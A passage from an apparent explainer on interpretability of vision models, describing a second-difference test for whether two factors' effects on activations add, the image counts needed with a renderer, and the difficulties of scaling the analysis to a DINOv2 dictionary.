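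Researchers can test this for two factors. If $a(u,v)$ is the activation when the factors have values $u$ and $v$, and $u_0$ and $v_0$ are reference values, then parts that add must satisfy

$$a(u,v) - a(u_0,v) - a(u,v_0) + a(u_0,v_0) = 0.$$

The size of the left-hand side, relative to the effect of each factor alone, measures how far the pair's combined effect departs from a simple sum. The robot study already has suitable data, because it combined ten arm positions with five object positions in each scene, though the researchers used the data to study the two positions separately. Twenty factors in a renderer, such as the sun's direction, the camera angle and an object's colour, form 190 pairs. With ten values per factor, each pair takes 100 images, so testing every pair takes 19,000 images of each object.

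The DINOv2 dictionary has too many pairs to test all of them, so researchers would have to sample them at random. The other tests also become harder at that scale. More comparisons produce more chance matches, and repeating the analysis with another seed requires matching thousands of blocks whose coordinates can rotate freely. An edit to one block may also change others, just as the gripper edits disturbed the arm.

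Researchers also can't vary most concepts by adjusting a single setting in a renderer. They can rotate a curve or move the sun, but no one setting takes an image from "rabbit" to "Valentine's Day". For such concepts, they have to rely on photographs in which many things change at once.
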